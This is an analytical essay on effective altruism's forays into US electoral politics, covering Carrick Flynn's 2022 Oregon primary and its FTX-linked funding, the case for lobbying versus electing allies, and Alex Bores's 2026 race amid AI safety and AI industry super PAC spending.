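An issue can become partisan even when its advocates stay out of elections. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 authorizes many of the federal programs for health emergencies, and Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019. In July 2023, renewal bills passed a House committee on party lines because Democrats wanted measures against drug shortages, the American Hospital Association reported. Many of the law's provisions expired that September, and Congress extended several of them only temporarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness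 Act* (2025). Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced a new bipartisan attempt on November 24, 2026, in *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), more than three years after the core authorities lapsed.

### Pulling the rope sideways

The post's advice to work on issues nobody is fighting over comes from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Policy Tug-O-War* (2007), Hanson imagines all possible policies as points in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. Political debate concerns only a few of them, such as the overall level of taxes or regulation. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal found that a single dimension, roughly left to right, explains 85 percent of the variation in congressional votes.

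Hanson compares each of these disputes to a rope with a crowd pulling at both ends. One more person can barely move it and has little reason to be confident about which way to pull. Hanson therefore recommends pulling the rope sideways, by proposing changes that neither side has taken a position on. Few people will resist such changes, and because few have thought about them, good ones are easier to find. On taxes, for example, a reformer could ask whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income, without trying to change the overall rate or the share the rich pay.

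In 2022 the movement's causes seemed to suit this approach. The post cited Pew surveys in which 1 to 2 percent of Americans named a foreign policy issue as the most important problem, and no more than 1 percent named advances in technology. It described the lack of organized opposition as the movement's main political advantage, which the movement would lose by running a candidate, because every candidate has an opponent.

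Hanson admits that it is harder to win support and attention for sideways proposals. Snyder-Beattie had seen the same problem with the pandemic plan. One commenter thought an elected effective altruist could solve this by being a loyal party member on ordinary issues and pushing the movement's causes on the rare occasions when they came up. The pandemic plan was also a poor example of a sideways proposal, because it called for $88 billion in new spending, and spending is one of the main issues the parties already fight over.

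The author acknowledged that the argument works only while the public cares little about a cause and does not link it to either party. AI meets those conditions less well now than in 2022. Outside groups spent heavily on Bores's primary, in which AI regulation was a major issue.

### Greenough's view from Oregon

Carol Greenough argued for approaching Salinas instead of running against her. Greenough co-chaired a county Democratic campaign committee and led a local group that had sponsored a candidate forum with Flynn. She had also counted Flynn's Oregon donors and found few, and she thought effective altruists should have taken the low number as a warning.

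Greenough wrote that voters sometimes saw three Flynn advertisements in an hour of television but still could not tell what he had done. According to his website, he had directed a billion dollars to children's health programs, and people asked her how and with whom. His childhood hardships made little impression in a state where many people had recently lost homes to disasters. Two of his rivals had worked for years as congressional aides, which made his confidence that he could sway Congress as a newcomer less convincing.

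Flynn's campaign had received about 450 contributions from outside Oregon. Greenough believed the same money would have done much more for pandemic preparedness if effective altruists had used it to approach Salinas. Before the general election, she asked Salinas about this, and Salinas said she would welcome help on legislation from Flynn or other experts. Greenough was raising money for Salinas at the time, so she had a reason to present Salinas favorably, but Flynn had also given Salinas the maximum $2,900.

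Other effective altruists objected to the campaign on democratic grounds. One forum member said it was undemocratic for a billionaire, even "our" billionaire, to flood a primary with money, and wanted the movement to become a constituency that lawmakers would listen to. The same person said a fellow organizer had been asked to fly to Oregon and knock on doors in the last days of the race, and disliked the idea of paying outsiders to canvass. A volunteer checked with the campaign, which said it had not paid for anyone's flight or offered to.

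The objection to billionaire money also applies to lobbying. A donor who pays for lobbyists gains influence that ordinary voters lack. Voters have no direct way to reject that influence, whereas voters in Oregon were able to defeat Flynn at the polls.

The same critic argued that donors should consider the merits of the candidate they might displace. Another member replied that politicians rarely improve the long-term future by accident, so a candidate with a specific plan to do so was worth far more than an ordinary good Democrat. The member also found nothing about global health spending in Salinas's platform.

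### Salinas's record in Congress

In July 2026 the House passed Salinas's Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which she led with the Georgia Republican Rich McCormick, and the bill went to the Senate. Some companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with industry and scientists on standards for these checks. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* says the standards would be voluntary and gives advances in AI and synthetic biology as a reason for acting.

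Rep. Andrea Salinas's work on AI has dealt with education. A bill she introduced with the California Republican Vince Fong would fund scholarships and create up to eight AI centers at community colleges. A House committee passed it unanimously in 2024, her office announced in *Salinas’ Bipartisan Bill to Promote AI Education Passes Committee* (2024). It did not become law that session, but the committee approved a new version in June 2026.

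The biosecurity bill is far smaller than the pandemic plan, but it is evidence against the assumption that only a candidate like Flynn would work on the subject. It also shows that a second-term member of the minority can get a modest bill through the House with a partner from the other party. It does not show that Greenough's strategy worked, because Salinas may have taken up the issue without encouragement from effective altruists. *Rep. Andrea Salinas Celebrates the Passage of Two Bipartisan Bills* (2026), published by her office, presents the bill largely as help for an industry important to Oregon.

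DNA screening is also a good test of Hanson's advice, because it has support from both parties and from major manufacturers. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. It takes full effect in October 2027. Privately funded buyers remain exempt (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, 2026). Despite the broad support for screening, bipartisan bills to cover the whole market have not become law. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) lists congressional gridlock among the remaining obstacles.

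### Lobbying compared with electing

A forum member asked Greenough whether she had data showing that lobbying works better than electing allies. She answered from experience, mostly in state politics, that lobbying had worked well with officials who shared her goals, especially committee chairs, who control what gets discussed. Her answer fits the post's point about seniority better than her own suggestion, since Salinas would be as junior in Congress as Flynn. Greenough also said she had moved from policy work into elections because electing informed people is sometimes the quickest way to change policy.

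One of the post's critics doubted that lobbying persuades many politicians, because politicians mostly consult groups that already agree with them. The author cited pork, the local projects that legislators add to spending bills, as proof that outside groups can get what they want without holding office. The critic thought that legislators go looking for these projects themselves because they want something to show their voters. If so, advocates for pandemic prevention need either a legislator who already cares about it or a proposal that also helps a legislator's district, as Salinas's bill does.

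Another commenter noted that the case for seeking office may be much stronger in other countries. The post's objections depend heavily on American institutions, including the filibuster and a two-party system in which a small movement has to join one side.

Nobody in the exchange estimated what a dollar of lobbying would achieve, but Snyder-Beattie's guesses provide a basis for comparison. If $1 million raised Flynn's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, and his victory raised the plan's chance of passing by 1 in 500, the donation raised the plan's chance by 1 in 25,000. Lobbying would be the better way to pass the plan if $1 million of it did more than that. A seat in Congress has other uses, so lobbying would have to achieve more to match its full value, but lobbyists can also work on several issues, and the money spent on them is not all lost if one candidate loses. The contribution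 limit made small donors hard to replace in Flynn's campaign, but no such limit applies to lobbying, so a single rich donor could pay for all of it.

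## Whether a large outside donor harms the candidate and the movement

Bankman-Fried's money paid for far more advertising than any other candidate in Oregon had, and Flynn's rivals attacked him mainly over that money. Soon after the vote, effective altruists largely agreed that the cryptocurrency connection had hurt him, but disagreed about whether the movement's reputation was also at risk and what the donor and the candidate should have done differently.

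### Cryptocurrency and the movement's name

Eth thought that being known as "the crypto guy" was a bigger handicap in a Democratic primary than he had expected. Being known as an effective altruist seemed to make little difference. Flynn had most of the traits that people had feared would make a candidate from the movement lose. He was publicly vegan, had spent years helping people in other countries, and had written about superintelligent AI with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His opponents used none of this against him, and two major articles about his ties to the movement were mostly favorable. These traits don't seem to have won him votes either, though a few people had hoped they would.

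The silence of Flynn's rivals about his effective altruism is weaker evidence than Eth made it because, as the July post against seeking political power argued, they had easier targets. Eth gave a similar explanation, that a rival would have had to explain effective altruism to voters before attacking Flynn for it.

Another forum member worried that an attack advertisement could be the first thing most voters learned about effective altruism, since only 6.7 percent of Americans in one survey said they had heard of it. A commenter estimated the true share at about a tenth of that, because people often claim to have heard of things they haven't.

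The journalist Matthew Yglesias agreed with Eth that voters had seen a crypto candidate, but he put more of the blame on poor explanation. In Slow Boring's *Understanding Effective Altruism's move into politics*, published the week after the primary, he noted that Flynn had hardly mentioned the movement until the final weeks. Yglesias found this understandable, because the ideas are unfamiliar and sound a bit weird. But he wrote that "you can't dump $12 million into a random House race" without people wondering why. He argued that to succeed in politics, Bankman-Fried would have to persuade people that his agenda was what he said it was, which required making effective altruism better known.

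Eth's remedy was a record in local office. Yglesias's would have been quicker, but it depended on voters believing the person they already suspected.

Eth also compared Flynn with the other, more experienced candidates Bankman-Fried supported that spring. Their opponents also called them tools of the crypto industry, but the attacks mostly didn't work, and several of the candidates had already won their primaries or were likely to. Eth doubted that the size of the spending explained the difference, because he thought voters would react to the $1 million or $2 million behind each of the others much as they would to $10 million.

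That may be true of a voter who reads about the money in a newspaper. It is less convincing for one who kept seeing Flynn's advertisements on television. The other candidates also had strong prospects before the money arrived, so their victories don't show that experience protected them from the crypto label. They may have lost some votes over the label and still won.

One forum member suggested that a super PAC with $1 million from each of 12 people who had made their fortunes in different ways would be more credible than one with a single donor. The proposal addressed appearances, but it would also have limited the damage if one of the fortunes had turned out to come from fraud.

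### What the collapse of FTX changed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, had secretly taken billions of dollars that customers had deposited with the exchange for trading. A federal jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March.

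Some of the stolen money paid for political donations. The revised indictment of August 2023 alleged that Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits for more than $100 million in contributions before the 2022 elections. At the trial, Peter Easton, an accounting professor testifying for the prosecution, traced customers' money to political contributions, investments and property.

Two FTX executives pleaded guilty to campaign-finance crimes. Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, admitted letting colleagues donate in his name, mostly to Democrats, with money from Alameda. Ryan Salame, who helped run FTX's Bahamian subsidiary, admitted to a similar arrangement for donations to Republicans. Federal law forbids donating in another person's name because the practice hides the real donor and gets around contribution limits.

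Bankman-Fried was never tried on a campaign-finance charge. The first indictment included one, but prosecutors dropped it in July 2023 after the Bahamas said it had not agreed to extradite him on that charge. They kept the donations in the case as part of the alleged fraud. After he was convicted, they decided against a second trial on other charges, partly because the first jury had already heard much of the evidence.

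The court case established less about the money spent on Flynn. Bankman-Fried gave to Protect Our Future in his own name, so those donations were not the kind of crime that Singh and Salame admitted. But he made them in the years when he was taking customers' deposits, and some of the money may well have belonged to those customers. None of the charges specifically concerned the Oregon primary, and prosecutors did not accuse Flynn or his campaign of wrongdoing.

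In February 2023, FTX's new managers wrote to politicians and political committees asking them to return donations by the end of the month, and warned that they might sue. The three main national Democratic committees had already said they would set aside more than $1 million to return. Money that a super PAC has already spent on television time is harder to recover.

The movement could have been hurt much more if Flynn had won the primary and then the seat. He would have been elected on November 8, 2022, three days before his main backer's company went bankrupt. Reporters and opponents would have had good reason to ask whether stolen money had elected the first effective altruist in Congress. Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the value of donating, written before Protect Our Future bought any advertising, did not account for this kind of risk.

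The movement's charities were exposed as well. The staff of the Future Fund, which made longtermist grants with FTX money, resigned on November 10, saying they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that funded it. They included Avital Balwit, who had managed Flynn's campaign. William MacAskill, a founder of the movement and an adviser to the fund, also resigned, and wrote that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles. Two months later *Doing EA Better*, an essay published anonymously by a group of members, criticized the movement's reliance on a few very rich donors and called for more varied funding.

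Yglesias's advice looks better in hindsight than his confidence in Bankman-Fried. He based his case for the donor's sincerity on Bankman-Fried's life story. Bankman-Fried grew up with a mother who defended consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action make it right or wrong. He blogged about utilitarianism in college and gave half his salary to animal charities while working on Wall Street. Yglesias concluded that the crypto businesses existed "to finance effective altruism". He disclosed that he had never met Bankman-Fried but was friendly with some of his political staff.

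All of this was evidence about what Bankman-Fried wanted, and little of it concerned how he made his money. Yglesias noticed part of the problem. He wrote that a person who runs an exchange in order to save humanity might lobby more ruthlessly than one who just wants to be rich, but he treated this as a worry for people who were already skeptical of cryptocurrency. He also mentioned that one of the people running Alameda was an effective altruist, Caroline Ellison, who would plead guilty to fraud that December.

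Some of Slow Boring's readers were more suspicious of where the money came from. One wrote that many people see crypto fortunes as the product of false promises to ordinary investors and so doubt the owners' altruism. Another asked how much weight to give a man's views on human extinction if his day job was selling Ponzi schemes. They were objecting to cryptocurrency in general and had no evidence that FTX was misusing customers' deposits.

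Even Bankman-Fried's sincerity is now in doubt. At the sentencing, Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried had wanted political influence and that his public support for regulating cryptocurrency had been an act. After the collapse, Bankman-Fried told an interviewer that he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats and had hidden the Republican donations. He may still have cared about pandemics, but Oregon voters who distrusted money they couldn't explain had better reasons than Flynn's supporters realized.

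### Alex Bores's primary

Bores's campaign in Manhattan, which ended on June 23, 2026, is a useful second case because he had the legislative record that Flynn lacked. The governor had signed his RAISE Act in December 2025. His largest outside backers openly wanted to regulate AI, the issue he was best known for.

Bores's main opponent among the outside groups was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light federal regulation of AI in place of state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a network that favors stronger safeguards, supported Bores. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that AI safety super PACs spent $19 million for Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put another $10 million behind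 Micah Lasher, who had once worked for Bloomberg and, like Bores, was a state legislator.

Bores's opponents attacked effective altruism by name. Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told The Verge that Bores was "bought and sold" by Anthropic, its investors, "the Effective Altruist community" and a network of fringe groups. Nguyen (2026) quoted him in *AI tried to bury this politician*, which reported how the attacks had made Bores better known. Eth's 2022 observation that opponents left the movement alone therefore no longer holds, at least for opponents who follow AI politics closely.

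It is harder to tell whether the label lost Bores any votes. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the EA Forum, mocked Leading the Future for sending voters mail that used tech insiders' terms, such as "doomer", which most of them had never heard. Other advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that had contracts with the immigration authorities. Nguyen reported that, according to the campaign, its own polling found that voters who had received negative information about Bores were more likely to support him. The campaign had an interest in publishing that finding, but an independent poll in May put Bores only two points behind Lasher.

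Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had lifted him to within a few thousand votes of the seat. Leading the Future began its attacks in December 2025, while Bores's campaign bought its first advertisement only on May 11, so the early attention probably helped. But outside groups also spent $19 million supporting Bores, and his rise in the polls doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

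He finished second with about 35 percent of the vote to Lasher's 39.

| | Flynn, 2022 | Bores, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elected office before the race | None | State legislator |
| Record on his main issue | Policy research | Sponsor of a state law |
| Outside money on his side | $13.2 million | About $19 million |
| Outside money on the other side | $1.2 million | About $18 million |
| Largest known source of his outside money | Sam Bankman-Fried | Anthropic |
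| Attacks on his backers | Cryptocurrency | Anthropic and effective altruism |
| His share of the vote | 18.4% | About 35% |
| Winner's share | 36.8% | 39% |

Bores did nearly twice as well as Flynn with a much smaller advantage in money, since outside spending in his race was almost even once Bloomberg's contribution is included. That fits Eth's view that a local record matters more than advertising, but Bores still lost to Lasher, who also had a local record and had stronger support from local politicians. Lasher was a former aide to Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, who endorsed him in February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). Salinas had similar advantages over Flynn.

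The comparison also gives some support to Yglesias. Voters could easily work out why AI safety groups wanted the sponsor of an AI safety law in Congress, whereas almost nobody could explain why a crypto billionaire cared about a new seat in Oregon. But the two races had different candidates, districts and opponents, so comparing them can't show how many votes a good explanation wins.

The money was still unwelcome after it had been explained. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. He treated Anthropic's support for regulation and the opposition from OpenAI's president as the same kind of interference, so voters who heard him would not have learned that one side was trying to restrain the industry. A safety movement that takes much of its election money from an AI company will find it hard to defend the distinction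 between the two sides.

Bores's loss did little harm to safety advocates' policy goals, however, because Lasher also supported regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers. Bores might have been a more expert and committed member of Congress on the issue.

### One large donor again

AI safety groups had more sources of money in 2026 than Flynn's supporters had in 2022, but one company still provided a large share. Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the Public First network, announced in June that it had raised $80 million. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that Anthropic had contributed $40 million and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given another $1 million.

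The route the money took makes its source difficult to see in official records. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's super PAC for Democrats, raised $20.7 million through September, about 94 percent of it from Public First organizations, according to the donor list in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). A voter who looked up the super PAC would find the name of a nonprofit, and nonprofits of this type generally don't have to name their donors. Anthropic's contributions are nonetheless public knowledge.

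Other groups came closer to the 2022 proposal for many donors. Dream NYC, which backed Bores, drew support from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Guardrails Alliance, made up mainly of unions and technology workers, pledged $250,000 for ads supporting him. The Verge (2026) reported that the alliance's co-founder told The New York Times it was not trying to match Leading the Future "with money or another set of billionaires". By late in the campaign, then, some of Bores's supporters thought it was worth publicizing where the money came from.

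The clearest damage from large donors in 2026 was to Leading the Future. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. A spokesman for Ron Conway, another major donor, said Conway regretted giving. The network received no new donations in the third quarter. Its founders had wanted to make an example of Bores, and they drew their own employees and investors into the fight.

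### The November results

In the general election, the Democrats backed by Public First won and most of its Republicans lost. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California among the winners. Among the Republicans Public First backed, four House candidates lost and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage counts.

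Two newer groups that oppose the AI industry spent against a total of 10 candidates, all of whom lost. Tomorrow Together opposed six and Guardrails Alliance opposed five, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups targeted.

Most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and many would have lost anyway. A national swing toward the Democrats would also have produced Public First's results, in which Democrats won and Republicans lost, even if the spending had no effect. The exception among the targets was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat. A Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, but one race isn't enough to show that Guardrails Alliance caused it.

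Jobs and Democracy PAC did well by number of races, but that count also ignores how much it spent on each one. By December 1, the PAC had spent $18.5 million on candidates, and $15 million of that, or 81 percent, had gone to Bores, who lost. It spent about $1.4 million in total helping Poindexter and Brooks and opposing Rutinel's Republican opponent.

Super PACs can raise their win rates by choosing safe candidates. For example, a group that backs ten candidates who each have a 90 percent chance of winning can expect nine victories even if it changes no votes. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

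The polls don't show clearly how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a New York Times and Siena poll before the election, fewer than 0.5 percent named either as their most important issue, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The questions differed, and someone who votes mainly on prices can still call AI a major factor when a pollster brings it up.

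Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. This suggests that opposition to the industry was already strong, and that super PACs campaigning against it may have followed public opinion more than they changed it. To measure the effect of the super PACs' money, researchers would need to compare the candidates who received it with similar candidates in similar districts who did not.
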